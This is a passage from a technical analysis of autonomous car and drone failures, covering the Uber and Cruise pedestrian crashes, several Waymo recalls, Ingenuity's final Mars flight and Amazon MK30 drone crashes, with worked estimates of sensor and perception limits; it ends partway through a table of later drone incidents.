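At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg and could no longer stop in time within Uber's braking limits. The software then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard, a delay Uber had added out of concern about false alarms. The operator received no alert during that second. The software then sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften a collision. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Braking immediately within the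 limits would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph, so the delay mattered less than the wrong predictions in the four seconds before it.

The fallback also failed because the operator looked down for five of the last six seconds, towards where she had put her phone. Uber had also arranged for the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. In Volvo's simulations of 20 versions of the pedestrian's movement, Volvo's braking system avoided a collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. These figures are optimistic because the simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

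The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and linked several contributing factors to Uber's poor safety culture. The software's first errors were in classification and prediction. The evidence for this is strong because investigators examined the sensor outputs and checked the car's recorded motion against Volvo's separate recording. It is less clear whether unfamiliar input caused the labels to change. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, but a person pushing a bicycle may still have been rare in the training data.

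After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's movement history when its label changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even if it cannot avoid a collision. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber told the NTSB the new software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact, though this is the company's own estimate for a case it already knew. Keeping the history is still a broader fix than adding a label for people with bicycles, because it also helps with a person pushing a pram or a shopping trolley.

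### The 2023 Cruise dragging case

Cruise, a robotaxi subsidiary of General Motors, hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes of a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. Exponent's review appeared alongside a law firm's report on the company's dealings with regulators, which Cruise (2024) filed with the state. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from both.

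A driverless Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman was crossing against the signal on the far side of the junction. During the 2.6 seconds she spent in the Cruise car's lane, the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its model predicted that she would be out of the way in time. She then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her path. The Cruise software's predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman were consistent with a collision almost two seconds before it happened, but the software did not account for that possibility.

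The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph and threw her into the Cruise car's lane, 6.6 metres ahead of the car. Exponent found that immediate braking would have avoided contact. Stopping from 18.4 mph in that distance takes an average deceleration of about 5.2 m/s², which is hard braking but possible for an ordinary car. The Cruise car sent its braking command half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph. By then its tracker had lost her and was recognising her only intermittently. The car braked because it detected that the space ahead was occupied, which did not require identifying the object.

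The front wheel ran over the woman, and the car stopped with her underneath. The software misclassified the collision as a side impact. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 7.7 mph. Cruise intended this manoeuvre to reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* attributes the decision to keep moving to errors about the woman's location, the part of the car that hit her and the car's own position.

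The car's bodywork blocked much of the lidar's view at such close range, but a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. The car stopped only after it detected a slipping wheel; otherwise, it might have continued for up to 30 metres. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over.

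The first impact therefore happened because prediction failed, and the dragging happened because the fallback response relied on wrong perception. Both findings are well supported because Exponent worked from detailed recordings, although Cruise paid for the review and published it with redactions. The law firm stresses in its report that the crash would not have happened without the Nissan's driver. According to Koopman, Cruise staff used the phrase "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether software could have tracked a person in such a collision.

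Koopman replies that a robotaxi must cope with other drivers' errors, and he has the better argument. Tracking a thrown body is difficult, which may excuse some of the delay in braking. But the car did not need to track anyone to stay still until a person had checked the scene, so that difficulty does not excuse moving off after the collision.

### Waymo's flood recall

In Waymo's account of its flood recall, the error came after detection. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, reached a flooded section of road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". Nobody was hurt, but ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo recalls its fleet of robotaxis* reports that the water swept the car into a creek, which Waymo's filing does not mention.

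The recall covers 3,791 vehicles, which Waymo says may slow but not stop for such water on faster roads. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) states more plainly that the software may let the vehicle slow "and then drive into standing water". Waymo told The Next Web (2026) that it had found "an area of improvement" for impassable flooded lanes on higher-speed roads and was adding safeguards.

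The restriction to faster roads suggests a trade-off, although the filing does not explain how the planner decides. Stopping in a lane creates a risk of its own, because a following car may hit the stopped one. A planner that minimises expected harm stops only if

p × (harm of entering deep water) > (harm of stopping),

where p is the probability that the water is too deep. If entering deep water is 100 times as harmful as stopping on a quiet street, the car stops there whenever p exceeds 1%. If stopping on a fast road counts as 30 times more harmful than on the quiet street, the car continues until p exceeds 30%. A planner with such weights would slow down and still drive into the flood.

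Waymo's wording fits a failure of action, but the evidence is only moderately strong because it comes from the manufacturer and concerns one event. The phrase "potentially untraversable" is also consistent with a perception error, since the software may have underestimated the depth, which a camera cannot see.

As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. These limits can prevent many encounters with floodwater during storms, but they would not help if a water main burst on a dry day. NHTSA noted in its letter of 11 May 2026 that the final remedy was still under development.

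### School buses and a disputed correction

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that displays its stop signals, and to remain stopped. On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a driverless Waymo reached a stopped bus from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove round the front of the bus near children who were getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's software was driving about two million miles a week at the time, so the agency thought earlier incidents of the same kind were likely.

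Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December because its cars could drive on when they should have waited for a school bus. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this behaviour to a software release dated 20 August, which changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. An older feature made the cars avoid obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. With the new prediction method, the software could treat a waiting car as obstructing the bus and move it on to clear the road. The car had recognised the bus, so Waymo's account points to a prediction error followed by a wrong choice of action.

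This explanation is more specific than the one for the flood because it identifies the release and feature involved. It also means that the cause was a software change rather than a distribution shift on the road, since stopped school buses were the same in October as in the spring. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed a correction that stops the cars from prioritizing clearing the way over waiting for the bus. Waymo reported 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

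The Austin school district disputed that the correction had worked. NHTSA asked Waymo in an email about a letter in which the district had listed 19 incidents (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). In one of them, according to the district, a student was still in the road (NPR, 2025). Five incidents occurred in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software (Axios, 2025, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*). The company believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. Its safety chief, Mauricio Peña, told NPR that high standards mean "recognizing when our behavior should be better". By mid-January 2026, the district's count had reached 24 (Ekbatani, 2026, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*).

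One of the later incidents had a different cause, a wrong answer from the remote assistant who served as the fallback. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped correctly for a bus that was picking up students. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The NTSB calls its account preliminary, but the sequence of events is fairly well established. Five other vehicles also passed the bus while it was stopped, which gives some context for Waymo's comparison with human drivers.

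On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a manufacturer's remedy was adequate. The query covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The agency opened it because "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. NHTSA will also try to identify what caused the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The NTSB is investigating another Waymo car that reportedly passed an Austin school bus illegally on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*.

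The correction may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them happened after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the correction was complete, and about 24 school weeks followed before the summer holidays. If the number of incidents per week had halved, 12 of every 21 incidents, or 57%, would still have happened after the correction. To measure the effect, NHTSA needs to know how often the cars met stopped school buses in each period. Waymo's figure is also incomplete evidence, because an incident leads to a citation only if someone records and pursues it, and few school buses run in summer. The later incidents do prove that the correction did not cover every cause.

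### Freeway work zones and the next variant

A second variant of a failure can appear soon after a correction, as happened with Waymo cars and closed freeway lanes. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into planned construction zones. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) states that the cars did not recognise the signs. The company restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve the cars' awareness of closures and their response to them.

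On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closure and entered freeway lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and in June it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. Waymo said the software in the Bay Area cars gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, did not recognise the work zone, or both.

Waymo's own evidence indicates that the Phoenix events were failures to recognise a closure, but it is unclear whether the software missed the signs or detected and misclassified them. Waymo's explanation of the Bay Area events suggests that the failure occurred between perception and action. If a car detects the cones but gives more weight to avoiding another vehicle, the fix is to change its priorities, not to improve sign recognition.

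The school bus incidents illustrate the same problem. Suppose a fleet wrongly passes stopped buses for three independent reasons, which cause 6, 3 and 1 incidents per 10,000 encounters. Correcting the first leaves 4 per 10,000, or 40% of the incidents, yet the correction may pass every test if engineers test it mainly on recordings of the first kind. Later releases can also undo a correct response, as the August 2025 change did when it interacted with a feature that had not caused this problem before.

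Some corrections cover more variants of a failure because they work whatever the original error was. Waymo's June update improved the recognition of work zones and changed the priorities, but it also made a car slow down when it detects that it may be in a work zone, which can reduce the danger however the car got there. Waymo also gave remote staff more ability to help. It began to resume freeway driving on 25 June and finished installing the software by 29 June.

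### The San Francisco power cut

Slowing down, stopping and asking for help are useful responses to many unfamiliar situations, but they can cause trouble when many cars need them at once. In December 2025, a fire caused a power cut in San Francisco that turned off traffic lights. HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix as New Crash Involving Child Raises* reports that Waymo cars stalled at the dark signals and blocked streets, and that one emergency vehicle was held up for 40 minutes. Waymo suspended its service, and staff had to retrieve at least 63 cars. HeadTopics is a news aggregator, so these figures are less reliable than those in the recall filings.

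The failure appears to have been in the fallback step, since stopping at a dark signal is a reasonable first response and the problem was that the cars did not move again. The evidence for this is weak without a record of what the software detected and why each car waited.

If the cars were waiting for remote assistance, the delay would depend on how many requested it at once. Suppose 200 cars each need one minute of an assistant's time. If the requests are spread evenly over ten hours, one arrives every three minutes, and a single assistant can handle them. If they all arrive together, 20 assistants need ten minutes to answer them, and cars that meet another dark junction rejoin the queue. Treating a dark signal as an all-way stop, as California law requires of drivers, would avoid many of these requests. The software would first have to distinguish a signal without power from a working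 LED signal that the camera captured between flashes.

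## How drones lose track of their position and height

Unlike a stopped car, a hovering drone has to correct its movement many times a second to stay in place, so it needs a continuous estimate of its position, speed and height. Outdoors, satellite navigation usually gives the position to within a few metres, which is too coarse for landing on a small pad. Deep inside a building or on Mars, there is no usable signal. Many drones therefore rely on visual-inertial odometry, which estimates the drone's motion from camera images and from accelerometer and gyroscope readings.

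### How visual-inertial odometry works

Accelerometers measure acceleration and gyroscopes measure rotation. Software can add up the accelerations to get speed and add up the speeds to get position, a method called dead reckoning. Its errors grow quickly. If an accelerometer reads too high by a constant b, the position is wrong by ½·b·t² after t seconds. An error of 0.05 m/s² therefore puts the drone 2.5 metres off after 10 seconds and 90 metres off after a minute. Camera images limit this drift in four steps:

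1. The software finds features, which are small patches of the image that stand out in every direction, such as the corner of a stone. A patch on a straight edge is less useful because it looks the same further along the edge.
2. It matches each feature with the most similar patch in the next frame. Some systems compare the brightness of the pixels directly, while others compare descriptors, lists of numbers that summarise each patch.
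3. It calculates which movement of the camera would explain most of the matches, and discards the matches that don't fit.
4. It uses the result to correct the dead reckoning. A program called a Kalman filter predicts the drone's motion from the inertial data, then shifts the prediction towards the camera's measurement. As when combining two measurements of one distance, the more accurate source gets the greater weight.

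The filter can also estimate the constant errors of the inertial sensors, so its position estimate drifts more slowly if the images fail for a few seconds.

The third step needs to know how far away the ground is. Suppose a camera with a focal length of f pixels points straight down from height h. A point on the ground at a horizontal distance X from the drone appears f·X/h pixels from the centre of the image. Between two frames taken Δt seconds apart, a drone flying at speed v moves v·Δt metres, so the point shifts across the image by

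f · v · Δt / h

pixels. With a focal length of 500 pixels, a speed of 5 m/s, 30 frames a second and a height of 10 metres, the shift is 500 × 5 / (30 × 10), or about 8 pixels. At 10 m/s and 20 metres it is exactly the same.

The images alone therefore cannot distinguish a low, slow flight from a high, fast one. *Towards Robust Monocular Visual Odometry for Flying Robots on Planetary Missions* (2021) states that, in general, a single camera cannot observe the scale of a scene. The software finds the speed by multiplying the shift by h / (f·Δt), so a height estimate that is 50% too large makes the speed estimate 50% too large. Accelerometers can supply the scale while the drone speeds up or slows down, but they reveal little about it in steady flight. Many drones therefore carry an altimeter, often a lidar pointing at the ground.

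Rotation also moves the image. If the drone tilts by one degree between frames, the image shifts by 500 × tan 1°, or about 9 pixels, which is slightly more than the shift from flying at 5 m/s. The gyroscopes measure the tilt, and the software subtracts its effect before calculating the speed.

### Conditions that break the matching

In poor light, photon noise makes each shift harder to measure. If every pixel has noise σ, and g is the change in brightness from one pixel to the next, the error in a patch's measured shift is roughly

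√2 · σ / √(Σ g²),

summed over the pixels in the patch. Suppose the edge of a stone covers 20 pixels, and brightness changes there by 10% of its average value per pixel. When each pixel collects 10,000 electrons, the error is about 0.03 pixels. At 25 electrons, with a read noise of 3, it is about 0.7 pixels. One pixel corresponds to 0.6 m/s in the earlier example, so the error in speed from a single stone rises from 2 cm/s to 44 cm/s.

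Averaging over 100 stones would reduce this to about 4 cm/s if their errors were independent. Odometry can therefore tolerate a lot of noise over ground with many features. It fails when the noise hides most of the features or the software matches them with the wrong patches.

As with a car's camera, a longer exposure adds motion blur. During an exposure of a sixtieth of a second, the ground in the example moves 4 pixels, which blurs small stones into their surroundings. A drone turning at 60 degrees a second blurs the image by almost 9 pixels during the same exposure, at any height.

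Fresh snow and fine sand offer few features to track. From 10 metres up, one pixel of the example camera covers 2 centimetres of ground, so grains of sand blend into an even grey. Sand ripples are large enough to see, but the camera can detect movement across a long, straight crest and little of the movement along it. Falling snow, smoke and dust cause a different error by adding moving features to the image. A drone's propellers can raise dust or loose snow during landing, when an accurate speed estimate matters most.

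When a drone flies over water, the features it tracks move. If a drone hovers above a river that flows at 1 m/s and its software tracks foam on the surface, the software calculates that the drone is moving upstream at 1 m/s. It corrects by flying the drone downstream until the drone drifts along with the river. The features all move together, so discarding the ones that don't fit doesn't help. Accelerometers don't reveal the error in steady flight either, because they can't distinguish a constant speed from standing still. A satellite position or a view of the riverbank would reveal it.

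Repeated patterns can also produce wrong matches that agree with each other. Seen from a height of 10 metres, paving slabs 24 centimetres wide repeat every 12 pixels. The true shift of 8.3 pixels between frames then looks the same as a shift of 3.7 pixels in the opposite direction, which would mean the drone was flying backwards at 2.2 m/s. The inertial data can rule this out, since changing from 5 m/s forwards to 2.2 m/s backwards between two frames would take about 22 times the acceleration of gravity.

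*Towards Robust Monocular Visual Odometry for Flying Robots on Planetary Missions* tested several recent visual odometry systems on MADMAX, a set of recordings from difficult, Mars-like terrain in Morocco, and found that the ones that match feature descriptors between images were not robust.

### Why a drone cannot simply stop

Visual odometry also fails on ground vehicles. *Perception-aware Autonomous Mast Motion Planning for Planetary Exploration Rovers* (2019) reports that it failed on the 235th Martian day of NASA's Mars Exploration Rover mission because the camera's view contained too few useful features. A rover can stand still while engineers on Earth decide what to do, and they often point its camera mast at ground with more texture before it drives.

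Only its propellers hold up a hovering drone, so an error in its estimated tilt makes it drift sideways. If it leans one degree further than the software estimates, it accelerates at 0.17 m/s². After 10 seconds it is moving at 1.7 m/s and has drifted almost 9 metres, ignoring air resistance. Wind can carry it further, and the battery limits how long it can wait for a better view. A drone can hold its height with an air-pressure sensor, but it must eventually land, and landing safely requires an accurate height and almost no sideways speed.

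The fallback may also depend on perception. Amazon's MK30 delivery drone makes what the company calls a safe contingent landing when it meets unexpected weather or obstacles or, in rare cases, when several systems fail. According to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, the drone switches to vertical flight and scans its surroundings for a clear landing spot. If it is landing because smoke or dust has obscured its sensors, the same smoke or dust could impair this search.

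### Ingenuity's last flight

NASA's small helicopter Ingenuity was the first aircraft to fly on another planet. Radio signals take at least five minutes to travel between Earth and Mars (*The Ingenuity Mars Helicopter Specified and Analyzed with the Real-time Mode-aware Dataflow*, 2025), so nobody could steer it during a flight. Its software compared features in each new image with stored features that served as temporary landmarks, and a Kalman filter combined the result with inertial and altimeter data. The filter estimated position, speed, orientation and the constant errors of the inertial sensors (*Profiling Near-Surface Winds on Mars Using Attitude Data from Mars 2020 Ingenuity*, 2024).

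The engineers designed this system for pebbly, flat ground and at most five flights. *Structure-Invariant Range-Visual-Inertial Odometry* (2024) confirms that it treated the terrain as a flat plane. A slope can greatly affect such a calculation. If the ground rises at 20 degrees, a point 5 metres uphill is 1.8 metres closer to a camera flying at 12 metres, so it shifts 18% further across the image than a point on flat ground would.

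Ingenuity worked so well that NASA flew it for almost three years, and in late 2023 it reached a part of Jezero Crater covered with steep sand ripples. On 22 December, Flight 70 crossed sand that NASA describes as the widest stretch of relatively featureless ground the helicopter had flown over. Flight 71 ended early with an emergency landing on 6 January 2024, apparently because the software could not track the ground.

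Flight 72, on 18 January, was meant to be a short vertical hop. NASA JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) reports that the helicopter climbed to 12 metres, hovered and began to descend 19 seconds into the flight. At about 20 seconds, the navigation system could no longer find enough features to track. By 32 seconds, the helicopter was on the ground and had stopped communicating.

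Photographs taken later indicate that the aircraft was moving sideways at high speed when it landed. In the scenario investigators consider most likely, it hit the slope of a ripple hard and tipped over so abruptly that all four rotor blades snapped about a third of the way from the tip. The damaged blades then shook the rotor violently enough to tear off the rest of one blade, and the resulting power demand cut off communications.

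NASA JPL gives no figure for the sideways speed, but a rough calculation shows it could build up quickly. Martian gravity is 3.7 m/s², so a one-degree tilt error left uncorrected for 12 seconds would produce a sideways speed of about 0.8 m/s, close to the helicopter's average descent speed of about 0.9 m/s.

Some parts of this explanation are more certain than others. The flight data show directly that the software ran out of features, but investigators estimated the landing speed from photographs and reconstructed the order in which the blades broke. Håvard Grip, Ingenuity's first pilot, acknowledged that several scenarios fit the data. According to SpaceNews, he gave the root cause as "visually bland terrain, possibly in combination with high local slopes". JPL, the NASA laboratory that built the helicopter, investigated the accident with AeroVironment, which had supplied major parts. Both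 were examining their own work, but their conclusion identifies a limit of their design.

### The Amazon crashes of December 2024

On 16 December 2024, an Amazon MK30 delivery drone was landing after a test delivery at the company's range in Pendleton, Oregon, when it cut power to all six propellers at 217 feet (66 metres). Four minutes later, a second MK30 did the same at 183 feet (56 metres). DroneDJ's *Amazon delivery drones crashed after mistaking rain for ground* (2025) reports that the NTSB told the New York Post the drones had "erroneously determined they had touched down".

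RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a copy of the NTSB's record, gives the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to the loss of power. The record doesn't mention rain or lidar. Those details come from NTSB documents reviewed by Bloomberg, whose article appeared in Claims Journal as *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025). According to the documents, the update had made the lidar sensors more prone to false readings in rain, and these readings caused the software to register that the drones had landed. Bloomberg reports light rain that morning. The mechanism is plausible because raindrops can reflect a lidar pulse before it reaches the ground.

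However, FLYING reports that the NTSB's final report records no rain in the area that day. Engadget's *Amazon puts its drone deliveries on hold following two crash incidents* supports Bloomberg's account by reporting that Amazon itself had linked the crashes to a software problem and light drizzle, but Engadget's source was probably also Bloomberg. The NTSB's record lists visual flying conditions, which can include light rain, and a weather station can miss a local drizzle. The false height, the false landing signal and the role of the software update are well established, but the role of rain is disputed.

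The previous model, the MK27, had two metal prongs underneath, called squat switches, which the ground pushed in when the drone landed. One of Bloomberg's anonymous sources said the software confirmed a landing only if at least two of three sensors (the lidar and the two switches) agreed. Amazon removed the switches from the MK30. Bloomberg could not establish why, but notes that engineers often remove parts to save weight and cost. The MK30 also drops packages from about 13 feet, whereas Amazon designed the MK27 to be able to land in customers' gardens.

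Requiring two of three sensors to agree can make false landing detections much rarer. Suppose that on each flight the lidar has a 1 in 1,000 chance of falsely indicating a landing, and each of the two switches has a 1 in 10,000 chance. If the errors are independent, at least two sensors will be wrong together about once in 5 million flights, compared with once in 1,000 for the lidar alone. Even if a software fault made the lidar wrong on every flight, the vote would be wrong only when a switch also failed, about once in 5,000 flights.

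Three people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the missing backup might have prevented the crashes. Amazon called the article misleading. Its spokesperson, Kate Kudrna, said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident. She also said that Amazon had found ways to replicate the removed sensors, that the MK30 was safer and more reliable than earlier models, and that regulators had validated the design.

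If the MK27's vote worked as described, two open switches would have outvoted a faulty lidar in this situation, though Kudrna is right that switches are not the only way to confirm a landing. She did not say whether the replacements were in place in December 2024, but if they were, they did not prevent the crashes.

How well contact switches prevent false landing detections also depends on the software's rule for using them. On 4 June 2019, an experimental passenger aircraft with no one on board, built by Aurora Flight Sciences, crashed while landing in Manassas, Virginia. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*, the aircraft's software switched to ground mode if the squat switches closed or if it detected a sudden spike in acceleration. Airframe vibration produced such a spike while the aircraft was still airborne, and the software reduced the motors to idle. The aircraft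 also had a radar altimeter, but the landing check did not use it in that test. One wrong sensor was enough to make Aurora's software falsely detect a landing, while the MK27's reportedly required two.

### Distribution shift or a fragile rule

Ingenuity's feature tracker and filter were hand-designed, so they had no training distribution. The helicopter flew outside the conditions its designers had assumed, which is closer to leaving an operational design domain. Engineers could have used more recordings of sand to find where the system stopped working, but not to retrain it.

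The Aurora crash shows that even a simple rule can fail for much the same reason as a learned model when engineers set its threshold from data. Aurora had based its threshold for an acceleration spike on earlier vibration measurements, and the vibration on the accident flight exceeded them.

Whether distribution shift contributed to the MK30 crashes depends partly on the weather, which is disputed. If it was raining, the crashes combined an unfamiliar input with a software change that made the lidar more sensitive to it. If it was dry, the weather had not shifted, and a defect in the update is the simpler explanation. Nothing published shows whether a learned model processed the lidar readings. In either weather, the rule for cutting the propellers was fragile, because a false height reading was enough to trigger it more than 50 metres up. The two drones failed within minutes of each other,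 which also suggests that a second lidar running the same software would have given little protection.

Dust is a clearer example of changed conditions. While its deliveries were on hold in early 2025, Amazon wrote that dust around Phoenix sometimes interfered with an altitude sensor and could, in extremely rare cases, have given the drone a wrong height. The company had expected more dust there than elsewhere and said the problem had never caused a safety issue in flight, but it still changed the drones. On 12 March, the Federal Aviation Administration approved updates that included the altitude-sensing system, according to Claims Journal. FLYING's *Amazon Drone Delivery is Back in Action* reports that deliveries resumed after a two-month pause.

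Amazon said it now uses several sensor inputs so that one wrong lidar reading cannot cause an accident, but it declined to explain how they work. A drone could check whether it has landed, without extra hardware, by briefly reducing its thrust. If a hovering drone reduces thrust by 20% for a fifth of a second, it accelerates downwards at about 2 m/s² and loses only 4 centimetres of height, while a drone on the ground does not move. The accelerometers can detect the difference in rain, dust or darkness, and the software can keep the propellers running if the drone starts to fall.

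## Wires, cranes and people seen from the air

A drone with an exact position fix can still hit an obstacle that is missing from its map, such as a new crane or a cable over a garden. It has to detect the obstacle in time to avoid it, but obstacles seen from the air often cover very few pixels. People are also harder to recognise from above, which matters when a drone needs to land among them.

### Size and outline from above

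An object of width W at distance d covers

f · W / d

pixels, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. With f = 1,000, a cable 10 millimetres thick covers half a pixel at 20 metres. A person's shoulders, about 0.5 metres wide, cover five pixels from 100 metres up.

Amazon says its delivery drones fly at between 115 and 400 feet (35 and 122 metres). As a drone climbs through that range, a 4.5-metre car shrinks from 129 pixels long to 37, and a person's shoulders from 14 pixels wide to 4. A longer lens makes everything larger but narrows the view. With f = 4,000, the cable is two pixels wide at 20 metres, but an image 2,000 pixels wide spans only 28 degrees instead of 90.

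A person's outline also changes with the viewing angle. Seen from the side at 100 metres, a person 1.7 metres tall fills a box of about 17 by 5 pixels. From directly overhead, only the head and shoulders show, in a box of about 5 by 3 pixels, and the legs that help street-level detectors are hidden. An open umbrella hides the whole person. If the drone stays at a height of 100 metres but looks down at 45 degrees, the person is 141 metres away but fills about 10 by 3.5 pixels because their height is visible again. A person directly below the drone can therefore be harder to detect than one off to the side.

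A car's camera stays at one height and looks roughly level, so distant people appear small and close to the horizon. A detector can learn this pattern, but on a drone the pattern changes whenever the aircraft climbs or tilts. Seen from above, a parked car or a person lying on the grass can also point in any direction in the image. Engineers can rotate and resize training images to prepare a model for these changes, but this doesn't add detail that the camera never recorded.

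For a model trained on street images, the aerial view is a covariate shift, because people look different from above but should still be labelled as people. Training on aerial images helps but doesn't cover every aerial view. Almansour and Tonguz's networks, for example, lost accuracy on aerial datasets other than the one they were trained on. The networks classified whole scenes, so the result doesn't show how many five-pixel people a detector would miss. Amazon's public descriptions of its MK30 drone don't include detection rates for any height, lighting or weather.

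### Why cables are hard to detect

A cable half a pixel wide and 20% darker than the ground behind it makes each pixel it crosses 10% darker. In daylight, with 10,000 electrons per pixel, that is about seven times the noise in the difference between two pixels. Software can also add up the differences along the cable's length. By day, the background is therefore a bigger problem than noise, because branches, fences and roof edges produce much stronger lines. Many detectors also shrink the image to save computing time. Halving its width and height halves the cable's effect on each pixel, to 5%.

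Standard bounding boxes are a poor fit for cables. A cable running from corner to corner of a 1,000 by 1,000 pixel image has a bounding box covering the entire image, but the cable itself fills less than 0.1% of it. Cable detectors therefore often mark individual pixels instead of drawing boxes.

The drone also needs to know how far away the cable is. Two cameras mounted side by side can measure this from the difference between their views, but if the cable runs parallel to the line between the cameras, every piece of it looks the same and the software cannot match the pieces across the two views. Radar can also measure distance, but a long metal wire reflects radar waves somewhat like a mirror, so it returns a strong echo mainly when the beam hits it at a right angle. A fibre-optic cable made only of glass and plastic reflects less, although some hang from a steel wire.

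### The Tolleson crane collisions

On 1 October 2025, two MK30 drones hit the same mobile crane near Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. Nobody was hurt, but both drones had substantial damage. The timeline below combines two NTSB accounts, one of the first drone in NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025) and one of the second in *Amazon MK30, N791PA, and Amazon MK30, N579PA, accident occurred on October 1* (2025).

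| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:30 | The crane arrives at the building site |
| 6:58 | Amazon's ground crews scan the area from rooftops and find no obstruction |
| 7:30 to 8:00 | Workers raise the crane |
| 9:47 | The first drone departs |
| 9:49 | The first drone hits the crane |
| 9:56 | The second drone departs |
| 9:58 | The second drone hits the crane |

Amazon's crews scanned twice a day, and the next scan was due around midday. The crane therefore stood for about two hours without anyone adding it to the drones' known obstacles. The NTSB's record lists daylight, calm wind and visibility of 10 miles, so poor visibility does not explain the collisions.

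The recorded heights are not fully consistent. Both drones were flying a route at about 200 feet. The crane's operator estimated that the crane reached 197 feet and that the drones hit it at between 150 and 165 feet. The first drone's data end at a height of about 200 feet, some 150 feet short of the crane, so either the drone descended in the last second or two or one of the heights is wrong. The second drone dropped from 200 feet to 60 in its last four seconds of data. FLYING notes that it is unclear whether this happened before the impact. The data end 160 feet beyond the crane, and an object in free fall drops 140 feet in about three seconds, so the drone may have fallen much of that distance after the collision.

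The drones probably hit the upper part of the boom, a 67-foot steel lattice. The record gives the crane's angle as 25 degrees. This must be the angle from the vertical, because a boom 25 degrees above the horizontal would need to be 467 feet long to reach a height of 197 feet. If the lattice was in line with the rest of the boom, it spanned heights from about 137 to 197 feet, which include the estimated impact heights.

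A lattice boom is harder to detect than a solid boom of the same width. A metre-wide lattice boom covers 10 pixels at 100 metres, but steel tubes 8 centimetres thick cover less than one pixel each, and the background shows between them. The drone's own movement also gives little information about the distance to something straight ahead. At 25 m/s, the drone covers 100 metres in four seconds, but between two frames at the start of that approach, the edge of the lattice moves only about 0.04 pixels across the image.

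Amazon conducted its own review and, according to CNN, was confident that "there wasn't an issue with the drones or the technology that supports them". But it added visual inspections to look for moving obstructions such as cranes.

Whether that statement is right depends on what Amazon designed the drones to do. The company plans routes around known buildings, bridges and power lines, and its description of the MK30 mentions using the cameras in flight to avoid other aircraft. If the drones relied on the map to avoid stationary obstacles while cruising, they may have worked as designed, and the fault was in a design that relied on a map several hours old. But Amazon has also written that its tests included putting a crane in a drone's flight path. If the drones were meant to detect and avoid such a crane, two of them failed to do so in clear weather. Amazon has not published the results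 of that test or the sensor outputs from Tolleson.

The second drone departed more than seven minutes after the first one's data stopped. A rule that suspends flights on a route when a drone disappears from it could have prevented the second collision, whatever the cameras detected. The public record doesn't show why Amazon launched the second drone, or whether its staff already knew about the first crash. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, an American pilots' group, argued that two crashes into one obstacle within minutes indicated a "systemic problem". That is reasonable, although the problem could lie in the scans and launch procedures as much as in perception.

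Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane* reports that the NTSB opened a Class 3 investigation, which looks for safety issues behind an accident. The record in NTSB Reports is a factual report that gives no probable cause, and the board does not appear to have published one since. A perception failure is therefore possible but not established.

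### Two cables and an apartment building

Amazon's drones have since hit obstacles at three delivery addresses, each time while climbing away after dropping a package.

| Place and date | Obstacle | Explanation so far | Perception cause established? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waco, Texas, 18 November 2025 | Internet cable | None reported | No |
| Richardson, Texas, 4 February 2026 | Apartment building | Amazon cites interference with satellite positioning | No |
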